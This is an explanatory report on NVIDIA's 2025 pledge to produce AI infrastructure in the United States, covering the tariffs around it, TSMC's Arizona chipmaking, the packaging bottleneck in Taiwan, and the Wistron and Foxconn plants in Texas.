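# NVIDIA's April 2025 pledge to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States

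## What NVIDIA announced in April 2025 and the tariffs behind it

NVIDIA, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the processors on which developers train and run large AI models, but it owns no chip factories. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, make the processors and build them into servers, and until 2025 they did most of this work outside the United States. On 14 April 2025, NVIDIA announced that it and its partners planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. That figure is the value of the goods, not the amount to be invested. Twelve days earlier, President Donald Trump had announced tariffs on imports from almost every country, and over the weekend before NVIDIA's announcement he had promised that computers would not be exempt.

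### What NVIDIA promised

The announcement covered both work that had started and work that NVIDIA hoped would follow. TSMC's plants in Phoenix, Arizona, had already started producing Blackwell, NVIDIA's data-centre chip generation at the time. Two supercomputer plants were coming in Texas, one with Foxconn in Houston and one with Wistron in Dallas. NVIDIA expected mass production at both to ramp up in 12 to 15 months, or between April and July 2026. It also said it was partnering with Amkor and SPIL on packaging and testing in Arizona, but gave no date. NVIDIA said it "plans to" produce "up to" $500 billion of AI infrastructure, so a smaller output would not strictly break the pledge.

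NVIDIA said without qualification that the new factories would, for the first time, produce its AI supercomputers "entirely" in the US. NVIDIA and its partners had commissioned more than a million square feet of space for them. Since volume production in Texas was still a year away, "commissioned" must mean that much of that space had been ordered but was not yet running. NVIDIA also expected the work to create hundreds of thousands of jobs and trillions of dollars in "economic security" over the coming decades, but did not explain how it reached either estimate.

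The five partners do quite different jobs:

- TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the world's largest contract chipmaker and makes the processors themselves.
- Amkor, an American company with its headquarters in Arizona, and SPIL (Siliconware Precision Industries), a Taiwanese one, package and test chips that others have made.
- Foxconn, the Taiwanese group best known for assembling iPhones, builds servers.
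- Wistron, a spin-off of the Taiwanese laptop maker Acer, does the same. Its Texas site is near Fort Worth, so "Dallas" in the announcement means the wider metropolitan area.

A subheading's claim that NVIDIA "opens first US factories" is imprecise, because its partners largely own the factories and pay much of the cost. NVIDIA's post the next day, *Everywhere, All at Once*, was a little more precise, saying that the company planned to produce the $500 billion of infrastructure "with its partners".

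### From wafer to rack

NVIDIA uses the term "AI supercomputer" for a rack, a cabinet of linked processors that it sells as one system. Whether a rack counts as American-made depends on the manufacturing step in question.

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. In a factory called a fab, machines deposit and etch circuitry on it in layers for around three months. Blackwell uses a version of TSMC's N4 process generation, the 4-nanometre class, and its successor, Vera Rubin, uses the newer N3. When the circuitry is complete, a saw cuts the wafer into bare chips called dies, which must be connected to power and memory before they can work.

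Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory into a working GPU, the type of processor that NVIDIA sells for AI. A Blackwell processor has two large dies side by side, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips around them. The stacks sit millimetres from the dies because AI work moves more data than ordinary memory can deliver. TSMC's packaging method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the dies and memory on a thin intermediate layer with very fine wiring, then places that assembly on a substrate, which connects it to a circuit board.

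The next stage is the superchip, a board that combines GPUs with a central processor (CPU). The GB200 has two Blackwell GPUs and one CPU, and the GB300 uses the later Blackwell Ultra GPUs. In the last step, workers install 36 superchips in a cabinet, along with power supplies, liquid cooling and the switches that let all 72 GPUs act as one machine, and test the complete system.

| Step | Main location before the pledge | Partner and place in the pledge |
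|---|---|---|
| Wafer and dies | Taiwan (TSMC) | TSMC, Phoenix |
| HBM | South Korea (chiefly SK hynix) | None |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan (TSMC, with contractors such as SPIL) | Amkor and SPIL, Arizona |
| Superchip board | Asia, mainly Taiwan | No separate mention |
| Rack | Taiwan and Mexico, with some final integration in the US | Foxconn, Houston; Wistron, Dallas area |

None of the five partners makes memory. Taken literally, "entirely in the U.S." would require American high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so NVIDIA either treated memory as a bought-in part or overstated its claim. Some server makers already finished racks in the US, but having the whole production chain there would be new.

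Mexico's part in that last step shows up in trade figures. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by a computer-industry lobby group, uses Census data on US imports of digital processing units from Mexico. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of units fell by 9%, while their average value rose three and a half times. The group attributes the change to more expensive servers.

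### The weeks around the announcement

In March 2025, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that higher US tariffs would have little short-term effect on the company and that it would move production to the US in the longer term. He gave no timeline, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to produce AI servers worth up to $500 billion in US*.

On 1 April the Commerce Department opened an investigation of chip imports under Section 232, the law that lets a president put tariffs on imports found to threaten national security. On 2 April Trump announced the "reciprocal" tariffs under a separate law on emergency economic powers. His order, the Federal Register's *Regulating Imports With a Reciprocal Tariff To Rectify Trade Practices* (2025), put an extra duty on all imports, starting at 10%, with higher rates for particular countries soon after. Taiwan's rate was 32% from 9 April, according to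 the law firm Kelley Drye's *Reciprocal Tariffs Don't Apply to Canada and Mexico*. The order exempted semiconductors, though only "for now", according to the headline of TrendForce's *Tariff Shake-up* (2025).

The 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods lasted one day. On 9 April Trump signed another order, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates to Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment*, which set a 10% tariff on goods from most countries, including Taiwan, from 10 April to 9 July.

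The important document for NVIDIA was the White House memorandum *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257* (2025), which Trump issued on 11 April. The exemption for "semiconductors" plainly covered loose chips, but it was less clear whether it covered servers, which are computers with chips inside. The memorandum listed the customs headings that the word included, among them 8542 (integrated circuits), 8471 (computers, including servers) and 8473.30 (computer parts). Trump backdated the exemption to 5 April and ordered refunds of any duty already collected.

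That weekend, Trump played down the exemption as a procedural step and pledged that he would still impose tariffs on phones and computers, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. Reuters reported that the administration planned to announce a tariff rate for imported chips within the next week. NVIDIA published its pledge that Monday.

The US government was tightening export controls at the same time. NVIDIA had weakened its H20 processor to fit earlier US limits on sales to China. On 9 April, the government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. NVIDIA disclosed this in a securities filing on 15 April and expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion. So the pledge brought no immediate relief on exports. The H20 dispute gave the company a second reason to want goodwill in Washington, but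 it is only a guess that this influenced the announcement.

### Which tariffs applied to chips and servers

Chips and servers from any country were exempt from the reciprocal tariffs for the rest of 2025. The April memorandum did not change the separate emergency duties on goods from China, Canada and Mexico, so a server's country of origin could still affect the duties owed on it. The general rate on Taiwanese goods was later 20%, and a trade deal in January 2026 cut it to 15%, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. lowers tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% in trade deal* (2026). Neither rate applied to exempt computers.

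The chip tariff that was a week away in April 2025 took nine months, and it came out very narrow. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It put a 25% duty, from the next day, on goods in three customs subheadings for computers and parts, but only if they contained a chip inside one of two performance bands:

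- total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
- total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. NVIDIA's H200, an older processor than Blackwell, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800, so it falls into the first band. White & Case's legal alert *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains why the bands are so narrow. Trump had agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to China if the US received 25% of the proceeds. The chips had to pass through the US for testing on their way to China, and the US collected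 its share through a tariff at that point. The second band fits a rival product, AMD's MI325X.

Blackwell's memory bandwidth is about 8,000 gigabytes per second, above the ceiling of both bands, so the January tariff did not apply to the product that NVIDIA had promised to make in America.

Even chips inside the bands are exempt from the duty if the importer declares one of seven uses, including repairs, research and use in US data centres, which the proclamation defines as sites with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, attributes $143.2 billion of nearly duty-free imports of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 to the data-centre exemption. This overstates the exemption's effect, because Blackwell machines would have entered duty-free without it. Even so, imports were still strikingly large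 more than a year after the pledge.

A wider tariff remained possible throughout. In the proclamation Trump reserved the option of "significant tariffs" on chips and products that contain them, and asked for an update on the data-centre market by 1 July 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the Commerce Department had published nothing by late August. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* cited a report that the exemption might end. On 23 October CCIA described the exemption as still in force and under review, and warned that tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, could have the same effect as ending it. The group estimated that a 25% duty on data-centre chips and servers would cost about $180 billion a year in lost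 investment and output. It was arguing for a broader exemption, so the estimate is best read as the industry's initial negotiating position.

### Whether making goods in America earned an exemption

Up to that point, NVIDIA's pledge had not earned it tariff relief under any rule in force. The January exceptions depend on what the buyer does with the chips, so building a plant in Texas does not qualify a company for one. The closest provision lets the commerce secretary exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

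Companies had promises about a tariff that did not yet exist. The proclamation suggested an "offset program" for firms that invest in US chip production, to accompany any broad tariff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described much the same design in remarks covered by Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, saying that firms that commit to American manufacturing would be exempt. Taiwan negotiated more exact terms. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms preferential treatment for Taiwan under any Section 232 chip tariff. According to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* (2026), a Taiwanese company planning a US chip plant could import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity duty-free, and 1.5 times its new capacity after completion. In May 2026 the two governments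 were still negotiating the quotas for individual companies.

A rack assembled in Houston is not subject to import duty, but the processors inside it may have come from Taiwan, and a broad chip tariff would apply to them. Without an offset, assembly in Texas would avoid tariffs only on the value added there.

### Did tariffs cause the pledge?

The White House credited Trump with NVIDIA's decision. Its statement on the day of the announcement, *TRUMP EFFECT*, listed the plan alongside pledges from Apple, TSMC and the OpenAI-led data-centre venture. Trump told reporters that NVIDIA had acted because of his election and "the thing called tariffs". On 15 April he promised on Truth Social that "All necessary permits will be expedited and quickly delivered to NVIDIA", and that other companies that made commitments would get the same. Grant's *NVIDIA Comes Home with "Made in the USA" Supercomputer*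 quotes the passage, which does not mention tariff relief.

Some outsiders agreed with him about the cause. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that NVIDIA would probably not have moved any production without pressure from the administration. Simon Lin, chairman of the manufacturer Wistron, said in July 2026 that the decision to build in Texas was "slightly forced by tariffs" but "became a reasonable one later on". Gordon (2026) goes further in *How Wistron's early Nvidia bet made it an unsung winner*, writing that avoiding tariffs motivated the decision to build the factories.

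But the Arizona plants are evidence against Luria's "any production". TSMC announced its project there in May 2020, and Blackwell production had started by the day of the pledge. A wafer takes about three months to make, and a fab must qualify a new product before that, so the decision to produce Blackwell there came well before the reciprocal tariffs of 2 April. Fortune also reports that the plan included work already under way. The reciprocal tariffs therefore cannot be the reason for the Arizona plants, though politics still played a part, since the first Trump administration had pressed TSMC to build there and the Biden administration subsidised the plants.

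Texas supports Trump's case better, though the evidence is mixed. Wistron had considered a move to the US for years. AI servers can weigh more than six tons, Gordon notes, which makes them hard to ship by air or sea and gives manufacturers a reason to assemble them near customers regardless of tariffs. But he also links the timing of Wistron's investment, made official in August 2025, to the 32% tariff Trump was then threatening against Taiwan. Servers had by then been exempt from the reciprocal tariffs for four months, so if Wistron was trying to avoid a tariff, it was one Trump might still impose under Section 232.

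The tariff threat probably influenced NVIDIA to some degree. It would explain why the company combined projects of different ages into one announcement with a very large number, on the Monday after a weekend of tariff talk. The threat may well have sped up the Texas plants too, though the chipmaking in Phoenix was coming anyway.

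## Making and packaging the chips in Arizona

TSMC makes Blackwell dies in Phoenix but sends them to Taiwan for packaging, because all of its CoWoS capacity is there. Two packaging plants under construction in Arizona should start operating between early 2028 and 2029, late in the four years that NVIDIA's pledge covers. The first Phoenix fab also cannot make the dies for Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, so the American share of NVIDIA's chipmaking could shrink before it grows.

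### The Blackwell wafers from Phoenix

On 17 October 2025 Jensen Huang visited TSMC's first Phoenix fab and signed what NVIDIA and TSMC called the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presented the wafer as a sign that Blackwell had "reached volume production" there. Six months earlier NVIDIA had said that TSMC was already producing Blackwell in Phoenix. The two statements are compatible if production in April meant trial wafers rather than chips for sale.

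Huang called it the first time "in recent American history" that the most important chip was being made in the country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* notes that IBM once briefly made a graphics chip for NVIDIA in New York, which may be why Huang said "recent."

NVIDIA did not give a number for "volume production". David Keller, who runs TSMC's North American business, told the crowd that "thousands" of Blackwell chips would come off the line, according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona celebrates Blackwell production with NVIDIA CEO*. Taken literally, that is a small number. A Blackwell die is close to the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres, and about 60 of them fit on a wafer. Each processor needs two dies, so a wafer with no defects gives about 30 processors. At that rate, 5,000 processors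 would take fewer than 200 wafers.

TSMC's page about its Arizona site mentions "tens of thousands" of wafers per month, a figure that covers the whole campus and every customer. Neither that page nor NVIDIA's October announcement gives a figure for Blackwell wafers or for Arizona's share of NVIDIA's supply. NVIDIA shares the fab with Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and AMD, which has approved server processors made there, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Apple's chips are far smaller than Blackwell dies, so its total can't be used to estimate NVIDIA's.

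The evidence on quality is better. TSMC's first fab has been in volume production on N4 since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Yield, the share of dies that work, is much harder to keep high when the dies are large. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any is roughly e^(−DA), where D is defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of one-centimetre-square dies have no defects, but only 45% of dies with eight times the area. Chip designers recover some defective dies by switching off the faulty parts. TSMC's early statements about Arizona's yields concerned smaller chips, as Tom's Hardware noted, so Blackwell was a more demanding test of the fab.

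In July 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) relayed a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that TSMC had just made some of the first GB300 GPUs in Arizona. The GB300 is strictly a board, so the report must mean the dies for its Blackwell Ultra processors. Tom's Hardware had guessed, without confirmation, that the October wafer already carried Blackwell Ultra dies. If the July report is right, that wafer probably carried the earlier Blackwell dies.

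### Why the dies go to Taiwan

A bare Blackwell die cannot run an AI model. It is half of a processor, and its contacts are too small and close together for an ordinary circuit board. It also has on the order of a hundred megabytes of its own memory, while the eight HBM stacks in a Blackwell Ultra processor hold 288 gigabytes. A large model's parameters have to be stored in the HBM, and the processor reads them repeatedly as it runs the model.

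Blackwell uses a version of CoWoS called CoWoS-L. TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in the layer beneath the dies that carry the dense connections between the two dies and from the dies to the memory. Coarser wiring in the same layer delivers power and connects to the substrate. The dies, memory and substrates must therefore all be at the packaging plant.

TSMC sends every chip from its US plants to Taiwan for packaging, a trip of about 7,000 miles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea and from the American company Micron's plants in Taiwan and Japan. Most of the substrates come from Japan and Taiwan. In July 2026, no plant in the United States made or packaged HBM.

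So NVIDIA's promise to produce AI supercomputers "entirely" in the US was untrue at this step. The October article in Tom's Hardware argued that the return trip largely cancelled the strategic and political advantages of the Phoenix wafers and left "only the symbolic part". It is right about the immediate risk, because a blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply of finished Blackwell processors even if the Phoenix fab kept running. But the fab is more than symbolic, because the US already has it and it takes longer to build than a packaging plant. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing the fab in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024, whereas Amkor expects to need a little over two years from groundbreaking to production at its Arizona plant.

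The same article suggested that making the dies in the United States would let NVIDIA avoid any tariff on Taiwanese goods, but the finished processor still returns from Taiwan as an import.

Packaging is also in short supply. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing packaging method because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC. Extra wafers from Phoenix will give NVIDIA more processors to sell only if someone has the capacity to package them. NVIDIA therefore has a commercial reason to pay for packaging in Arizona, whatever happens to tariffs.

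The latest reports of dies being flown to Taiwan for packaging date from July 2026. The flights had almost certainly not stopped by early December, because TSMC's Arizona packaging plant was still in early construction, according to GeekRadar, and Amkor's first building was not due for completion until mid-2027.

### The American packaging plants

Three projects are meant to fill the gap. Even on schedule, all three would come late in the pledge's four-year period, which ends in April 2029.

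| Project | Construction began | Production expected | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | October 2025 | Early 2028 | Advanced packaging and testing |
| TSMC, Phoenix | By April 2026 | By 2029 | CoWoS and 3D chip stacking |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | April 2026 | Second half of 2028 | HBM packaging |

Amkor's campus is the closest to opening. The two-phase project will cost $7 billion and include up to 750,000 square feet of cleanroom. About $400 million in funding comes from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip plants. Apple and NVIDIA are the campus's lead customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

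In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement for TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor. This makes the campus more useful to NVIDIA, because TSMC could send wafers across the Phoenix area for packaging and still sell NVIDIA a finished processor. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, said the aim was a full US supply chain, from silicon to tested, packaged devices. But Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) calls the agreement a "collaboration framework" and gives no volumes or prices.

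A month later, on 23 July, Amkor announced a multi-year agreement with NVIDIA to develop packaging and testing methods and expand Amkor's US capacity. Amkor's *$1.5 Billion Multi-Year Advanced Packaging and Development Agreement* (2026) gives $1.5 billion as the figure for the whole agreement and says NVIDIA "will provide a prepayment". Babu (2026), in *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal*, describes it the same way. The prepayment itself may therefore be less than $1.5 billion. Neither account explains how Amkor will repay it. Customers who prepay for chip capacity usually get the money back as credit against later orders, and this agreement may well work like that.

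Even so, the agreement is the strongest evidence that NVIDIA means to fix the packaging gap. It is worth about a fifth of what the Peoria campus will cost, and companies do not normally pay in advance for capacity they do not expect to use. The agreement does not commit NVIDIA to leaving Asia, though. Amkor describes the collaboration as "spanning Asia and the United States" and the Arizona plant as a complement to its Asian ones.

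TSMC had begun early construction of its own packaging plant by late April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) gives 2029 as the latest opening date. TSMC executives have promised CoWoS capacity in Arizona before 2029. However, when the company marked the start of its next Arizona fab in December, it did not specify which chips the packaging plant would handle or when.

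It is unclear whether SPIL has built anything in Arizona. A July 2026 Tom's Hardware survey of American plants covers Amkor, TSMC and SK hynix but does not mention SPIL.

Memory will take longest to bring to the US. SK hynix is spending $3.87 billion on the Indiana plant, which will package HBM4E and HBM5, two later generations of memory. Blackwell uses the older HBM3E, so the plant won't supply it. Packaging is also only the last step in making memory, and the dies inside the stacks could still come from South Korea. Micron is building US plants that will make memory dies as well, but Tom's Hardware doesn't expect AI processors with even US-packaged memory until around 2028 to 2029.

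Intel already does advanced packaging at scale in the US, stacking its own chips in New Mexico. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million AI processors in 2028. But Intel was not on NVIDIA's list of manufacturing partners in July 2026, and NVIDIA could not simply send Blackwell dies to New Mexico, because it designed them for TSMC's packaging method.

A tax deadline may have helped bring some of these projects forward. Companies can claim a federal tax credit worth 35% of their investment in a chip plant, but only if construction starts by 31 December 2026. The many groundbreakings in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the plants will open on time.

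### Vera Rubin and the second fab

Even a finished packaging plant in Arizona would need dies made on the right process. TSMC's first Phoenix fab runs N4. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia begins volume production of Blackwell chips in TSMC's Arizona fab* (2025) notes that N4 was already two generations behind TSMC's newest technology when Blackwell production began. NVIDIA designed Blackwell for N4, but Vera Rubin uses N3. To make Vera Rubin on N4, NVIDIA would have to redraw much of the chip, which would then be larger and use more power.

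N3 will come to Arizona with the second fab, whose schedule has moved several times:

- In December 2022, TSMC (2022) planned to start 3-nanometre production there in 2026.
- The target later slipped to 2028, according to NIST, the US standards agency, which publishes details of the government's chip subsidies.
- TSMC then brought it forward to the second half of 2027.
- In October 2026 it narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on its earnings call.

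The latest date looks credible because TSMC has finished the building and was installing machines in October. This matches the timetable that *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July. NVIDIA's chips may not be the first that the fab makes in volume, since each customer has to qualify its own designs there and other companies want N3 too. TSMC is adding N3 fabs in Taiwan and Japan and converting older machines in Taiwan to N3.

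Until the second fab is ready, Vera Rubin dies have to come from outside the US, in practice from Taiwan. If NVIDIA qualifies the design promptly, the first Arizona dies could be ready in late 2027, shortly before Amkor expects to start packaging. It is unclear whether NVIDIA will make Vera Rubin in Arizona at all. In its October 2025 announcement, NVIDIA listed 3-nanometre chips among those that TSMC would make there, but did not say that they would be its own.

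In the meantime, the American content of NVIDIA's newest systems may fall. A Blackwell rack can contain dies from Phoenix, but the first Vera Rubin racks cannot, even if workers in Texas assemble them. Wistron plans to switch its Fort Worth plant to Vera Rubin boards, so the processors it installs there may go from having some American silicon to having none. Saleem expects TSMC to be able to do all the work on Blackwell and Rubin in the US once its packaging plants open, but Tom's Hardware expects the whole Blackwell family, and probably the first Rubin generation, to reach the end of their product lives before a fully American production route exists.

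### TSMC's $265 billion in Arizona

TSMC is spending far more in Arizona than any of NVIDIA's other partners. Its commitment has grown in steps:

| Date | Total commitment |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion |
| December 2022 | About $40 billion |
| By April 2024 | $65 billion |
| March 2025 | $165 billion |
| July 2026 | $265 billion |

At the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, Wei said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said that this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion announced in July, and that the total "remains US$265 billion" (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The White House repeated $365 billion when Reuters asked about the difference. TSMC's figure is the better one, since the company is investing its own money and the Commerce Department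 gave the same total in July.

At least $165 billion of this, or 62%, predates NVIDIA's pledge, including the N4 and N3 fabs, which TSMC had announced by December 2022. NVIDIA could take credit for filling part of these fabs with orders, but its pledge did not cause TSMC to build them.

The other $100 billion is harder to attribute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade and investment deal that the US and Taiwan reached in January 2026. Wei cited strong demand from TSMC's leading US customers. NVIDIA is surely one of them, so its orders probably influenced the decision, but they would have done so even without the pledge.

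The new money will probably add little to NVIDIA's output by April 2029. It is for more packaging plants and for fabs that will run 2-nanometre and newer processes. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule. The fifth fab has no public production date. The third, part of the earlier plans, should be in volume production by the end of the decade. Chen reports that TSMC will start installing machines there in September 2027, so production might just begin before the pledge's four years end.

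Taiwan will keep most of TSMC's newest capacity. Once all the announced Arizona fabs are complete, the state will have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years.

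## Building the systems in Houston and Fort Worth

Once packaged processors come back from Taiwan, workers mount them on boards and assemble the boards into racks. NVIDIA assigned this work to two Texas plants in its pledge. Wistron's plant in Fort Worth opened on 21 July 2026 and makes superchip boards, not racks. Foxconn's plant in Houston had probably not reached volume production by early August 2026, and its status in December is unclear.

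### Wistron's two buildings in Fort Worth

In the summer of 2025, Wistron bought two industrial buildings at AllianceTexas, a 27,000-acre development in north Fort Worth. The building at 15200 Heritage Parkway, now the D1 plant, has about 325,000 square feet, and the one at 14601 Mobility Way has about 767,000. El Paso, Nashville and Fremont, California, had competed for the project, according to CommercialSearch's *Hillwood’s AllianceTexas Lands $760M AI Deal*.

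Wistron bought an existing building for D1 and registered a $150 million renovation with the state, as Duke reports in *Nvidia partner buys Alliance-area site for supercomputer factory*. Work could begin on 7 August 2025 at the earliest, so Wistron fitted out the plant in less than a year, which it could hardly have done without a finished shell. NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth* describes D1 as a "greenfield" plant, though that term normally means new construction on an empty site.

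Three figures for the investment are in circulation:

| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $687 million | Summer 2025, before Wistron bought the Mobility Way building | Planned spending on both buildings |
| $761 million | August 2025 | Both buildings, including land |
| $700 million | July 2026 | D1 alone, according to Wistron |

The two figures from 2025 differ because the plan grew. Dallas Innovates' *NVIDIA, Wistron Kick Off Start of AI Supercomputer Factory in Fort Worth* puts the increase at about $100 million over the amount the city council first saw. CommercialSearch splits the $761 million into more than $580 million for Heritage Parkway and about $181 million for Mobility Way.

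The $700 million figure is harder to interpret. Wistron's press release, *Wistron Celebrates Grand Opening of First U.S. Smart Factory* (2026), gives it as the cost of D1. NVIDIA does the same in one passage but elsewhere calls the plant "part of a combined $700 million investment". If D1 alone cost $700 million, it exceeded its 2025 budget by about $120 million, and the two buildings together would come to about $880 million. Alternatively, the companies may have rounded up the old $687 million total and given it as the cost of the building they were opening. TrendForce's *Wistron Produces First U.S.-Made GB300 Baseboard* gives "nearly US$700 million", which would be consistent with rounding. The $761 million is the safest figure for the whole project because it comes with a breakdown, though it was a budget, not actual spending.

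In June 2025 the Fort Worth council approved $30 million in tax abatements for Wistron over ten years. The discount starts at 70% for Heritage Parkway and 50% for Mobility Way, and each can rise by ten percentage points if the company meets all the city's requirements. Denton County added eight years of abatements, capped at $5 million if Wistron completes both sites. The total of about $35 million is less than 5% of the planned investment, or about $39,000 for each of the 888 jobs local officials expected. Incentives of that size may have helped Fort Worth beat El Paso or Nashville, but they probably had little effect on whether Wistron built in the US.

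At the opening, NVIDIA reported more than 500 new jobs and said it expected 1,000 by the end of 2026. That target is higher than the officials' estimate for both buildings, even though only D1 had opened. But reaching the "hundreds of thousands" of jobs in the pledge would take hundreds of plants like this one, so most of those jobs would have to be in construction and at suppliers.

Wistron's plant has moved a manufacturing step to Texas, but Simon Lin, Wistron's chairman, told Gordon that the company had to ship in all its equipment from Southeast Asia because it could not buy it in the US. Wistron also trained its workers "from scratch", which Lin said took more time.

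### Boards, not racks

D1 has two production cells, one for the GB300 superchip and one for its Vera Rubin successor. In July 2026 only the GB300 cell was producing. NVIDIA said the plant was scaling up during the year toward a target of "tens of thousands of boards per month". At 36 boards per rack, 10,000 boards would fill about 280 racks.

TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, reports that D1 does "L6-level" assembly and testing. On the scale server makers use for stages of production, level 6 is roughly a finished board, level 10 is a complete server, and level 11 is a tested rack. For the GB300, each server is a tray, a flat unit that holds two superchips with their cooling and network connections, and each rack holds 18 trays. D1's output is therefore far from what NVIDIA calls an AI supercomputer.

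Huang blurred this distinction at the opening ceremony. He described a machine with one and a half million parts, weighing two tons and costing $4 million, which is the whole rack, and said that "we're producing them like phones, right here in Wistron". Other accounts are more precise. NVIDIA's own customer story about the plant, *Wistron Accelerates and Scales Advanced Manufacturing of AI Infrastructure*, uses the phrase "server building blocks", and Wistron's release places the plant in an "upstream layer" of the supply chain.

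In describing the opening, neither company said where the boards are assembled into racks. Foxconn's Houston plant is one candidate, since Foxconn plans to make GB300 trays there. Foxconn also builds AI servers in Wisconsin and California, and before the pledge most racks came from Taiwan and Mexico. NVIDIA supplies several competing server makers, so the boards probably go to more than one of these places, and some may well be sent abroad and return in finished racks.

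Wistron plans to extend production at the site from chip modules to whole systems, according to a Commercial Times report cited by TrendForce. The report gives no date.

Wistron also has a second plant, D2, to open. CommercialSearch reported in 2025 that both buildings should be running by early 2026, but in July 2026 Lin still described D2 as a future plant, with twice D1's capacity. D2 is presumably the Mobility Way building, which has more than twice D1's floor space. TrendForce's report of Lin's remarks gives no opening date.

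Huang said that D1 accounts for about 5% of NVIDIA's manufacturing output. He presumably meant the plant at full production, since it was still scaling up. If so, D1 and D2 together would handle about 15% of NVIDIA's mid-2026 output. But Huang said that demand was doubling every year. If output keeps pace, the same two plants would account for 7 or 8% a year later, and Wistron would have to keep adding capacity in Texas to hold its share.

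### Foxconn's plant in Houston

According to TechInformed, NVIDIA says the Houston plant is 242,287 square feet, about three-quarters the size of D1. NVIDIA's posts about the plant do not give its cost or number of jobs. In mid-2025 TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that Foxconn planned to start making GB300 servers there in the first quarter of 2026.

The evidence on whether volume production has begun is contradictory:

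- In October 2025 TechInformed, reporting a Foxconn statement, described Houston as a plant that already "manufactures" NVIDIA systems.
- In March 2026 a Foxconn engineer said that the company planned to put robots on a GB300 production line there in mid-April.
- In July 2026 Lee, in *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (2026), called D1 the first US mass-production plant among the companies that design and build servers for NVIDIA.
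- On 5 August 2026 NVIDIA updated a post on its American projects in which Foxconn "is building" the Houston factory.

None of these items is conclusive. Foxconn had said in October 2025 that it was scaling up AI server production in three states, so Lee's "first" is hard to take literally. Part of the NVIDIA post is also out of date, since it still lists Wistron's plant as "planned" two weeks after the plant opened. Even so, the two later items support the same conclusion. NVIDIA also held public ceremonies for the first Phoenix wafer and the first Fort Worth board, and it would probably have done the same for the first Houston server.

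Most likely, Foxconn had a pilot line in Houston by the spring of 2026 and was still finishing the factory in August. NVIDIA writes on its data-centre platform web page that Foxconn "is working with NVIDIA to manufacture" servers in Houston, which could describe either a running plant or one in preparation.

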